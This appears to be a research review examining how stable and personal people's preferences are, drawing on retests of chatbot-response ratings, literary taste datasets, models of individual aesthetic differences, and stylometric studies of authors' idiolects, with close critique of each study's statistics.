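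These figures can be converted to agreement on pairs, for comparison with retests that used pairs. Eight pictures moving an average of 1.07 ranks each add up to about 8.6 ranks of movement. By a standard inequality, the number of pairs that changed order is between half this total and all of it, or 4.3 to 8.6 of the 28 pairs in a set. So the undergraduates agreed with themselves on between 69% and 85% of pairs. Agreement in the three-day retest of AI responses was near the bottom of this range. The undergraduates probably weren't just copying rankings they remembered, because in studies reviewed by Pugach and colleagues, people with Alzheimer's disease ranked most kinds of picture about as consistently as healthy people of their age, despite much worse memory for the pictures.

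Some existing datasets contain accidental retests. PRISM is a collection of ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to chatbot responses in 2023. Some of these people sent nearly the same prompt more than once, got nearly the same response, and rated it again. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that annotators' answers may not reflect real preferences, reports 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them (19.9%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. The two results are hard to reconcile, because those 136 pairs would have to differ by more than 58 points on average.

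Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which the prompt and response were identical but the ratings differed by 15 points or more. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed 25 cases as ratings that reflected no preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the ratings differed, so they don't show how often people rate inconsistently. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated up to four opening responses at once on a slider without visible numbers, so the greeting's score may also have depended on what else was on the screen.

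Dropping people who contradict themselves can change the result. In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased toward leniency. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A researcher who kept only the most consistent readers of fiction could likewise end up with those who love or hate nearly everything.

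### Telling a change of mind from noise

Over longer periods, a mismatch can also mean that the reader's taste has changed. If she judges a pair in five sessions and answers A, A, A, B, B, she may have changed her mind, while A, B, A, A, B looks more like indecision. For a single pair this is weak evidence, because coin tosses produce both sequences equally often. Over many pairs, agreement falls as the time between answers grows if readers are changing their minds, whereas with pure noise, answers a week apart match as often as answers an hour apart.

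Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate change from noise in moral choices. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as the number of dependents and years on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The patients' positions and the order of the facts were shuffled each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Five sessions took about eight days on average.

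The first measure, response stability, is how often a person gives her own most common answer to a repeated comparison. People departed from that answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 32% of mismatches in the three-day retest of AI responses, which counts how often two answers to the same comparison differ. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time gives two different answers 32% of the time. So at the 20% end of the range, people choosing between patients were about as inconsistent as people choosing between chatbot responses.

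The second measure, model stability, is how much the rule behind a person's choices stays the same across sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how much each person's models agreed, beyond chance, on 10,000 random comparisons. A person can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Someone who always weighs the facts the same way but wavers on close calls has a stable model and unstable responses. Someone whose weights gradually shift may still give the same answers to the six repeated comparisons.

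They split the participants at the median on each measure:

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable responses | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable responses | 55 | 153 |

The median split labels about half the people unstable on each measure, however steady they are, so the table shows how the measures are related but not how common instability is. The models would also differ between sessions even if nobody changed, because each fits eight weights to 60 noisy choices. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which is better evidence of real change, though the correlation was only −0.12.

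People with stable responses came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they cared about or getting tired, and a model should follow their later answers only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which it was, and suggest asking people for their reasons. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. In three of four tests, the errors for the unstable group also grew as the questions got further from the session used for training.

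These methods would work for prose, but the rates from the kidney experiment are a poor guide to how stable taste in prose is. Each patient in the experiment is described by eight numbers, so a participant can adopt a rule, such as always favoring the patient with more dependents, and apply it every time. A reader has to notice the qualities of a text before she can weigh them, and she may notice different ones the second time. A joke or a plot twist also works differently on rereading. These differences would make taste in prose look less stable than the kidney choices. But most adults have spent decades deciding what they like to read and have never had to allocate kidneys, which might make their taste in prose more stable.

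### What people say they want, two years apart

Among large comparisons, the one spanning the longest time concerns stated preferences. In November 2023, participants in PRISM wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them, from 52 countries, what they had written and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it did. Over the same period, the share of these participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

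The 92.0% probably overstates how stable their wishes were, because people shown their own words are inclined to agree with them. Wu's participants accepted most of the choices falsely attributed to them. Those choices were only moments old and concerned unfamiliar texts, so people are likely to be more careful about a statement of their own wishes. But few people would disown a general wish, such as a request for accurate and polite answers, even if someone else wrote it. A researcher could check the figure by asking people to write a new statement before seeing the old one, or by showing some of them a stranger's statement as a control.

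Although 92.0% of participants said their statement still fitted, 46.8% chose to change it. Kirk and colleagues describe the changes as small, with an average of 121 single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. That is roughly the length of a sentence, which could be a substantial change to a statement of two to five sentences. They also sorted the wishes into themes, and only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. However, more than half the participants left their statements unchanged, so most of the 2025 text was bound to match the 2023 text.

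None of this shows whether the same people would choose the same texts two years later. Even within one session of the 2025 experiment, people's answers depended on whether they were asked to rate or rank. After talking to four chatbots, participants ranked their highest-rated one first only 68.8% of the time. Pugach and colleagues could cite only one study of choices repeated after about two years, in which four adults judged rectangles fairly consistently. In another study they cite, nine adults judged shapes about five months apart, and their two sets of judgments correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7.

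### Repeated readings of prose

Published retests of what people like to read are hard to find. Pugach and colleagues noted in 2017 that few studies had followed individuals' preferences in art, music or literature over time. Some researchers have asked people to judge the same texts twice, but not how much they liked them.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts for how subjective they were and later scored 250 of them again. Two annotators' new scores correlated with their own old ones at 0.58 and 0.42, but the 250 included some texts on which annotators had first differed by more than 50 points, and these are likely to be the hard cases. The two annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68, which suggests that they had come to understand the task more similarly. A retest of taste could have the same problem if readers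 are still working out what the question means during the first round.

In a study by Shvets, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labeled each episode's role in the story, using seven categories such as "contact", "exchange" and "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the episodes began and only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement on labels. In two of the myths, the expert used much the same sequence of labels each time, but often started a given label one step earlier or later.

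This is a single reader interpreting ancient texts, and she may well have liked the myths equally each time. But how much people like a story often depends on how they interpret it. If a reader sees a scene as a reconciliation in March and a surrender in October, her opinion of the ending could change even though her taste has not.

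## Measuring how far readers agree about texts

Researchers often ask several readers to judge the same prose, but seldom ask them to judge it again later. The readers' agreement measures shared taste, but their disagreement mixes personal taste with occasion noise, the variation in a reader's judgments from one occasion to the next.

Chung and colleagues collected the LiteraryTaste dataset from 60 freelancers in English-speaking countries. Each reader judged 100 pairs of texts, choosing the better one or answering "unsure". The texts were 150-word passages taken at random from old novels, recent fiction, poems, stories posted on an internet forum and stories written in a workshop. Three readers judged each of the 2,000 pairs, and in 600 pairs a language model had written one of the two passages.

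Two readers who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs, so a raw agreement rate makes people look more alike than they are. Chung and colleagues therefore used Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P$ is how often two readers of the same pair give the same answer, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if everyone answered at random but used each answer as often as the readers did overall. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa across the 20 groups of three readers was 0.14. If readers chose the first and second text about equally often and were rarely unsure, $P_e$ is about 0.5, two readers agreed on about 57% of pairs, and all three agreed on about 36%, compared with 25% if each had tossed a coin.

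The groups' values ranged from −0.02 to 0.38. With 100 pairs per group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.06. The actual standard deviation was 0.10, so some groups probably had more taste in common than others.

A kappa this low also limits how accurately a population model can predict individual choices. When the two answers are equally common, kappa equals the average of $\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the general preference on a pair. If the general preference were equally strong on every pair, it would be $\sqrt{0.14}$, or about 0.37, and a model that always picked the more popular text would match 69% of individual choices. The limit is lower if some pairs divide readers more evenly than others, and it is about 65% if general preferences are normally distributed. A model that reliably did better than 69% would have to use information about the individual.

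### Personal and majority models of the same choices

For each reader, Chung and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 90 of her 100 choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every choice had been used for testing. These personal models were right 75.8% of the time. A model of the same kind, trained on the majority verdict for each pair, predicted majority verdicts with 67.7% accuracy. A commercial language model predicted those verdicts about as well without seeing any examples.

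The two figures measure success at different tasks, so the eight-point gap between them is not the individual share of taste. The majority verdict of three readers is easier to predict than one reader's choice because some of the noise cancels. If each reader picks the more popular text 69% of the time, the majority picks it 77% of the time. The majority model would match individual readers' choices only about 60% of the time, assuming it does equally well on unanimous and split verdicts. Correcting for the difference in tasks would widen the gap.

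A second problem has the opposite effect and inflates the reported accuracy. Training ran for ten rounds, called epochs, and Chung and colleagues kept the result from whichever epoch did best on the test pairs. With only ten test pairs, one of the epochs is likely to do well by luck. The best of ten independent coin-flip guessers would score about 74% on average. Successive epochs of one model make similar predictions, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. If a model's true accuracy were 62% and its ten epochs varied only as much as three independent models would, picking the best epoch would give about 75% on average.

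They selected the epoch for the majority model in the same way, but each test had about 200 pairs, so the best of ten coin-flip guessers would average only 55%. Selection therefore inflated the personal figure far more than the majority figure. This selection also casts doubt on the finding that 15 of a reader's choices are enough to reach about 70%.

The 75.8% figure is well above the limit for a population model. If it were sound, it would be strong evidence that readers have personal tastes in short literary passages and that 90 choices are enough to learn them.

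Logistic regression gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the results. It provides a cleaner test because no one had to choose a training epoch. Chung and colleagues took the features from two other models, one that represents a text's meaning and one that represents its style.

| Model | Choices used in training | What it predicts | Accuracy | Selection on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
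| Personal, fine-tuned | 90 | One reader's choices | 75.8% | Best epoch on 10 pairs |
| Majority, fine-tuned | About 1,800 majority verdicts | Majority verdicts | 67.7% | Best epoch on about 200 pairs |
| Personal logistic regression | 90 | One reader's choices | 62.4% | None |
| Pooled logistic regression | About 4,900 | Individual choices | 55.1% | None |
| Shared weights with small adjustments | About 4,900 | Individual choices | 62.4% | Stopping point, on hundreds of choices |

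Personal logistic regression beat the pooled version by seven points. But the pooled version correctly predicted 74.7% of the choices it had trained on and only 55.1% of new ones, so it had mostly learned patterns that don't hold outside its training data. The last model in the table avoided this problem. It has one set of weights for everybody and adjusts them slightly using each reader's answers to a questionnaire. Its accuracy was 64.2% on its training data, 62.4% on new choices by the same readers, and 63.4% on readers who weren't in the training data. The researchers used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, but with hundreds of test choices this can't have raised the model's scores much. Personal logistic regression was no more accurate than this model.

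The shared model had more than fifty times as much data, so the tie doesn't rule out personal taste. It could mean that 90 choices by the reader being predicted are about as useful as 4,900 choices by many people. A model that started from the shared weights and then adjusted them to a reader's own choices might beat both. Nobody judged a pair twice, so the kappa of 0.14 doesn't settle how much taste is shared either. Shared taste would make up about 39% of the stable part of these readers' preferences if they agreed with themselves 68% of the time, as people did in the three-day retest of AI responses, and all of it if they did so only 57% of the time.

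Chung and colleagues also had a language model label the passages on 13 dimensions, and estimated which of these each reader liked. Readers as a group preferred suspense, vivid sensory detail and themes of identity, and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. Most individuals had fairly weak preferences, though one strongly preferred dialogue. Estimates from 100 choices are noisy, so the most extreme readers are probably less unusual than they appear. Readers came close to a consensus in favor of passages written by a language model over those written by people. Each reader judged about 30 such pairs, and only six of the 60 readers chose the human passages more often.

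### Readers with literary training

Professional readers tend to prefer human writing to AI writing, but other readers may not. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets in which 101 people had rated 1,471 short stories and synopses, some written by people and some by AI. Business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, and literature students preferred it in 23%. Critics and other experts preferred it in 13% of comparisons in one dataset and 2% in another.

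To find out what explained these verdicts, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the sentiment varies. They trained a separate model on each reader's ratings and recorded how much each feature contributed to its predictions. They then sorted the readers into two clusters by these contributions, without using information about who the experts were. Most lay readers fell into one cluster, where sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. Most experts fell into the other, where themes, rhythm and sentiment mattered more. Literature students were split between them.

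The program may have sorted readers partly by dataset, since each group of readers judged different texts. The business students compared synopses by ordinary writers with the output of a small, older language model, while one group of experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-4 and similar models. A feature can't help predict a reader's ratings if it hardly varies among the texts she saw, so two groups with identical tastes could end up in different clusters. The method also ignores whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature, so a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them would both have a high number for sentence length. Marco and colleagues worked out the directions afterwards from the average features of the texts that each group favored.

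*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) avoids the first problem because both kinds of reader judged the same pairs of literary excerpts. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 among readers with a master's degree in creative writing. Among other college-educated readers, it was between 0.08 and 0.26, a range that includes the value from LiteraryTaste. If the two answers were equally common, two trained readers agreed on 71% to 84% of pairs and two general readers on 54% to 63%. Writing programs may teach a common standard, or their graduates may judge more carefully and so with less noise. Having both groups judge the excerpts again would help to tell these explanations apart.

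If training does produce a common standard, some of what the variance model counts as personal taste is shared within groups. Suppose critics like exactly the stories that the public dislikes. Each critic's ratings then differ consistently from the average, and the variance model assigns those differences to the reader-by-text effect. But a developer could predict them just by knowing that the reader is a critic, so one model for critics and one for the public would work as well as a separate model for each reader.

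Training annotators together can also create agreement. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs for creative writing, all written by AI. Its annotators trained for eight hours, discussing their disagreements, and then scored each text from 0 to 3 against a rubric. The researchers screened out texts with factual or serious grammatical errors. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the texts did not differ greatly in length. A model scores well by predicting the majority's preference under a rubric, so the test can't measure how well it predicts an individual reader's preferences.

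Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, barely above guessing, although one reached 62.6% on the English pairs. (Two have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error, but leaving one out changes the average by less than a point.) The best model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. So there was a shared preference to learn, and the conventional models mostly failed to learn it. Reasoning alone can't explain the best model's scores, because two other models that reason first scored between 50% and 63%.

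The best model's accuracy may be partly due to text length. Among the English pairs, the preferred texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones and included some very long texts. A model that chose unusually long texts would have gotten some pairs right regardless of style.

### Ratings of books and fragments

Few studies divide the variance in ratings of prose into components. The largest, *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025), analyzed 566,121 ratings by 67,012 people on Goodreads, a website where users rate books from one to five stars. The remainder in this table is 100% minus the paper's percentages for books and readers.

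| Ratings included | Book (shared taste) | Reader | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.2% |
| Fiction only | 3.2% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| Genres the reader has rated highly before | 3.9% | 22.6% | 73.5% |
| Practised reviewers | 7.7% | 18.2% | 74.1% |

Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that reviews contain up to ten times more information about the reviewer than about the book, and they defend an "extreme perspectivism" about literary quality. The reader column doesn't support this, because it measures how generously people rate books overall, not which books they prefer. Personal taste is part of the remainder, which also includes noise.

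The low share for books is more relevant, but it partly reflects who rates what. People mostly read books they expect to like. A novel that would bore the general public gets its ratings from the few people who sought it out, which hides a difference that would show up if readers received books at random. Editors have also rejected the weakest manuscripts. Goodreads users don't have to prove they have read a book, and careless ratings would dilute any agreement. This may partly explain why the share for books was twice as high among practised reviewers, who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews.

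A popular novel's average rating can still be highly reliable. If two readers' ratings correlate at only 0.035, the formula for alpha gives the average of about 250 ratings a reliability of 0.9.

Rosenbusch and Korthals also looked for agreement in what people wrote, using a language model to record whether each of 26,699 fiction reviews mentioned things such as boredom, confusion, the characters or the author's style. If one reviewer reported feeling addicted to a book, another reviewer of the same book was about 1.5 times as likely to report it. A reviewer who had reported feeling addicted to one book was twice as likely to report feeling addicted to another. Some of this consistency is probably habit, since people have favorite things to say about books just as they have favorite scores.

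Readers agreed more when they all read the same fragments without knowing who wrote them. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020), in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, gave 48 Dutch readers eight 250-word fragments from novels and asked how literary each one was, on a seven-point scale. Four of the novels had received high ratings for literariness in an earlier survey of about 14,000 people, and the other four middling ones. The fragments' average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 5.8. Differences between fragments account for about 18% of the variance in ratings, as estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. This is five times the share for books on Goodreads, though eight fragments are too few for a precise estimate.

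For most of the 48 readers, ratings correlated above 0.4 with the survey averages for the whole novels. For comparison, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites an average correlation between one person's ratings and the group's of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. But calling a passage literary is different from liking it. A reader can recognize the kind of prose that wins prizes and still dislike it, much as the women in Vienna could guess which faces other people would find attractive.

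Agreement depends on what readers are asked in other studies too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from earlier work. Experts deciding whether a narrator is unreliable had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.75. Three comedians judging the originality of jokes reached only 0.19, and scientists reviewing manuscripts averaged 0.17 across 48 studies. Kappa also depends on the number of possible answers and how common each one is, so small differences between studies mean little. The large differences here suggest that readers agree more when they interpret a text than when they judge its quality.

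The critic I. A. Richards had about 100 literature students write down their impressions of 13 poems, and he concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts from a hundred readers. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* describes later work, including a statistical reanalysis of his data, which found significant agreement on 37 of 40 rating scales. The students' responses therefore had something in common. However, with that many readers, agreement can be statistically significant even when any two of them barely agree, so Richards may have been nearly right about individuals.

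### Emphasis, reversals and quirks

Two groups of readers can have the same kappa and disagree in different ways. Some readers may care more than others about the same virtues, or some may dislike what most people like. A reader may also love one story for a reason that has nothing to do with its general features, perhaps because it is set in her home town. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested for these three forms of disagreement by building a series of models, each of which allows one more form than the last. In simplified form, reader $k$'s score for item $i$ is

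$$\text{score}_{ki} = \sum_d a_{kd}\, w_d\, f_{id} + u_{ki}$$

Here $f_{id}$ is the item's position on a feature $d$, such as how abstract a painting is, and $w_d$ is the weight people in general give that feature. The multiplier $a_{kd}$ is the reader's own adjustment to that weight, and $u_{ki}$ is her quirk about that item.

The simplest model has no individual differences, so every multiplier is 1 and every quirk is 0. The emphasis model allows any positive multiplier. A reader with a multiplier of 0.5 cares half as much about the feature as people in general but still prefers the same end of it. The reversal model also allows negative multipliers, which can change a choice even when the texts differ in only one respect. In Higashi's full version, this model can also mix features. The last model adds the quirks.

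Higashi fitted these models to ten public datasets and tested them on people who were not in the training data. Each model estimated a new person's adjustments from some of their judgments, usually 20 or 100, and predicted the rest. If allowing reversals improves these predictions, then people differ in more than emphasis. The gains in this table are increases in the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

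| What people rated | Raters | Gain from emphasis | Further gain from reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 2,501 | 0.033 | About 0 |
| Artworks | 553 | 0.123 | 0.021 |
| Some of the same artworks, rated by students in Japan and China | 129 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Photographs, first dataset | 175 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Photographs, second dataset | 68 | 0.029 | 0.003 |

The gain for faces is based on 20 ratings per person, and the other gains on 100. People differed in how much they cared about a given feature of a face, but Higashi found no statistical evidence that anyone preferred the opposite of what most people liked. In a separate dataset, where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, no one's feature weights ran against the general preference overall.

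For artworks, people differed mainly in how much they liked abstract or figurative art, and 28% of the 553 raters fell on the opposite side from the general preference. Raters' positions formed one cluster rather than two, with the general preference only 0.62 standard deviations from neutral. A normal distribution centered there would put 27% of people on the opposite side, close to the observed 28%. Many of these people would have only a mild preference, so sorting everyone into lovers of abstract art and lovers of figurative art would exaggerate most people's taste.

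The 28% depends on who the raters were. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, the gains from both emphasis and reversals were much smaller. The gains in the original sample stayed large when Higashi cut it to the same size, so the number of raters doesn't explain the difference. It might come from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale.

Those students also rated fashion and landscapes. Students who went against the general preference in art were no more likely to do so in fashion or landscapes. But those who stayed close to the general preference in one domain tended somewhat to stay close in the others, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.29. If writing works the same way, knowing that someone's taste in poetry is the reverse of most readers' would not help predict whether her taste in email is too, though knowing that her taste in poetry is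 conventional might help a little.

Jokes are the only texts in Higashi's ten datasets. More than 11,000 people rated jokes from a set of 150, and the average rating predicted individual ratings worse than in any other dataset, with a correlation of 0.34. Allowing for reversed preferences added only 0.004 to 0.007, so weak agreement is poor evidence that readers want opposite things.

The emphasis model can't rule out reversed tastes in jokes, because it learns its own features and can imitate a reversal with the right pair. Suppose one feature measures how crude a joke is and another how clean it is, with general weights of 1 and 2. People in general then prefer clean jokes. A reader with multipliers of 3 and 1 has weights of 3 and 2, so she prefers crude jokes even though both her multipliers are positive. Higashi therefore also estimated people's weights directly from their own ratings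 of faces, artworks and photographs. He tested the model with quirks only on faces, and adding quirks did not improve results for faces the model had not seen. Much of the disagreement about jokes could be quirks, noise or both.

Higashi tested no stories, essays or other longer prose, but studies of literary reading contain hints of each form of disagreement. One of van Cranenburgh and Koolen's fragments ends with a woman thinking "I am Mrs Pacman. Bite, swallow, gone." Many readers remarked on the line. One found it surprising and cited it to justify rating the fragment 6 out of 7. Another cited it to justify a 1, complaining of a jumble of old-fashioned words and modern imagery. These two readers noticed the same feature but disagreed about whether it made the fragment more or less literary.

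Mak, Faber and Willems (2022), in *Different routes to liking*, examined whether readers differ in what makes them like a story. They combined three studies in which 270 people, mostly students, each read two to four of nine Dutch literary short stories. Participants rated how much they liked each story and how well 11 adjectives, such as "sad", "witty" and "suspenseful", described it. Mak and colleagues reduced the adjectives to five qualities (interest, sadness, suspense, amusement and beauty) and let the effect of each quality on liking vary from reader to reader. They found that these effects did differ between readers. Two to four stories per person is enough to show this variation across the group, but far too few to establish what any one reader cares about.

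The adjectives also describe each reader's own experience. Two people may both like funny stories but disagree about which ones are funny. Something similar seems to happen with poems. In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017) had people rate haiku and sonnets for vividness, emotional content and appeal. The readers largely agreed about whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative but disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing. The best predictor of a poem's appeal to a reader was how vivid she found its imagery. In *The Influence of Sensory Modality on Aesthetic Judgments of Poetry*, Frame, Mehl and colleagues (2024) studied 233 people, some of whom heard the poems read aloud. They also found low agreement about appeal, and vividness was again its best predictor.

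Readers may want the same thing from a poem and find it in different poems. Higashi's models would not easily capture this, because they give each item a single position on every feature. If one reader finds a haiku about a frog vivid and another finds it flat, the difference could appear in the models as different feature weights or as a quirk, even if both readers value vividness equally. A reward model that gave the haiku one score for vividness would have the same problem.

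## Finding the features that tell writers apart

Researchers can study writers' habits directly from their texts, whereas they have to ask readers what they like. Stylometry uses these habits to identify authors, and it works well enough to pick some bloggers out of 100,000. This success is compatible with individual differences making up a very small share of the variation in writing, because a program can add up thousands of differences between writers that are each too small to notice.

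### Whether everyone has an idiolect

*Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) starts from the position that every native speaker has an idiolect, a personal version of the language that shows in the combinations of words they choose. Coulthard's best-known example is the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the US mail between 1978 and 1995. After the *Washington Post* published his 35,000-word manifesto, a man told the FBI that it sounded like his brother's writing. In the brother's cabin, agents found a 300-word article with similar wording. A linguist working for the defense picked out twelve of the shared words and phrases, including "clearly", "presumably" and "at any rate", and argued that anybody making a case might use them. The FBI then searched the internet and found about three million documents that contained at least one of the twelve. Only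 69 contained them all, and each was a copy of the manifesto.

The search is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of twelve words appeared in a tenth of all documents, independently of the others, only one document in a trillion would contain all twelve. Searching for almost any dozen words from a long text will therefore lead back to that text. The evidence against the brother was that a second text shared the items. A better test would have measured how often two unrelated writers on the same subject share that many.

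Coulthard himself considers the "linguistic fingerprint" a misleading metaphor, because a fingerprint contains everything needed to identify its owner, while even a very large sample of writing contains only part of an idiolect. Forensic linguists also rarely have a large sample. Many of the threatening letters and suicide notes they examine are under 100 words, and they can work with these mainly because other evidence has usually narrowed the possible authors to fewer than a dozen.

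In *What is to be learned*, Labov (2012) takes nearly the opposite view, that the individual "does not exist as a unit of linguistic analysis". He argues that children aim to speak like their community, even when their parents speak differently, and that this leaves individual variation too small to matter to a linguist. In one of his examples, eleven members of the Jets, a group in South Harlem, sometimes dropped the final *t* or *d* of a word. In words like "mist", they dropped it 90% of the time before a consonant and 49% before a vowel. In past tenses like "missed", the rates were 46% and 7%. Individual speakers followed this pattern closely, except where they supplied only a few examples.

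Labov's counts support him. Ten of the eleven speakers dropped the final consonant of words like "mist" before another consonant at rates that differed about as much as expected by chance. The eleventh dropped it less often, in 9 of 15 cases. But each of the ten supplied only 12 to 42 examples, too few to reveal lasting differences of a few percentage points. The counts also cover only pronunciation, and people may differ more in their choice of words.

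In *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, Nini (2023) argues that people store and reuse chunks of language, from word endings to whole phrases, rather than building sentences word by word. Repetition makes a chunk more entrenched, until the person produces it automatically. Nini defines a person's grammar at a given time as the set of chunks entrenched beyond some threshold, and an idiolect as the series of these grammars over a lifetime. One writer might have stored "try to", "rather than" and "sort of", and another "try and", "instead of" and "kind of". Because no two people have heard and repeated exactly the same language, Nini proposes as a principle that no two people have the same grammar at the same moment.

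This principle doesn't specify how much people differ. Nini describes a weak form, in which people differ just enough for others to identify them, and a strong form, in which the grammar that speakers seem to share is largely an illusion. Successful identification is evidence for the weak form only.

Stylometry may also be detecting people's choice of register. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes Grieve's (2023) comparison of two columnists from similar backgrounds who wrote for the same newspaper. One mostly told stories about past events, while the other explained things using long noun phrases, and the frequencies of their function words differed accordingly. A model trained on either writer's columns could learn to imitate those columns, but it would have learned something about that writer's emails only if the difference came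 from a general habit rather than from an idea of what a column should be.

### Six kinds of feature

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", mostly mark grammatical relations. Writers can hardly avoid them, so even a fairly short text contains many. In an experiment that Wang describes, Baayen and colleagues (2002) had eight Dutch literature students write nine texts each on set topics. They could correctly identify which of two students had written a text 81.5% of the time using the frequencies of 60 function words, and 88.1% of the time using those of 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

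Nini suggests that how often a person uses common words like "the" is a by-product of the chunks of language they have stored. Someone who writes "try and" and "half of", for example, will use "and" and "of" slightly more than someone who writes "try to" and "half the". These counts could then identify a writer, even though writers don't choose how often they use each word.

Character sequences are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation, usually two to four characters long. They capture spelling ("organisation" or "organization"), tense ("-ing" or "-ed") and many function words. *Using word n-grams to identify authors and idiolects* (Wright, 2017) reports that in Grieve's 2007 comparison of features in newspaper columns, character sequences told two authors apart with 93% to 94% accuracy, compared with 53% for three-word sequences, which is little better than guessing. Character sequences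 also reflect the subject of a text, since "bio" is more common in an article about biology.

Punctuation and spelling can be more personal than vocabulary. When Grieve used word frequencies to identify which of forty columnists wrote a text, adding punctuation raised accuracy from 45% to 61%, though editors may have chosen some of that punctuation. Misspellings and habits like writing "cuz" for "because" are even more distinctive, but a short text may well contain none of them.

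Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, found that even capital letters help tell writers apart. They trained several small models on authorship verification, deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, using Amazon reviews cut to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in how they divided up the text. One that treated "cat", "Cat", "CAT" and "caaats" as different was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 67.8% for one that used whole words from a fixed list.

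Wright studied recurrent word sequences partly because they are easier to explain to a jury. He used emails by 176 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Johnson and Wright (2014), in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, count 63,369 emails in this collection. Many employees asked colleagues to look at a document, but only one wrote "please review and let's discuss". Nini reports that Wright could use such sequences to attribute even fairly short emails by twelve of the employees. Wright explains the sequences by entrenchment, meaning that people who make the same request every day settle on one wording and use it without thinking.

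Some phrases that look personal are common in a particular kind of speech or writing. Wright describes how Mollin (2009) searched three million words by Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, for phrases like "entirely understand" and "absolutely committed". Mollin found 42 that he used unusually often. Only 25 were left after she removed those typical of a register, such as parliamentary speech, and those he did not prefer to their synonyms. Stock expressions such as "in the end" are less useful. Larner (2014) found that texts by the same author shared more of them on average than texts by different authors, but not enough to identify who had written a given text.

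Syntax is the arrangement of words and clauses, such as whether a writer puts the main point first and adds details or delays it until the end. Syntactic preferences seem to add little to what word choice already reveals. Zhu and Jurgens tested this by scrambling reviews and retraining their best model. They measured its success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random pair of texts by the same author gets a higher similarity score than a random pair by different authors. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

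| What the model could use | AUC on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 0.909 |
| Sentences in random order | 0.895 |
| Words in random order | 0.856 |
| Function words, with content words hidden | 0.858 |
| Content words, with function words hidden | 0.870 |

Content words did slightly better than function words, perhaps in part because people review things that interest them. The two sets also contain much of the same information, since either one alone achieves most of the full score.

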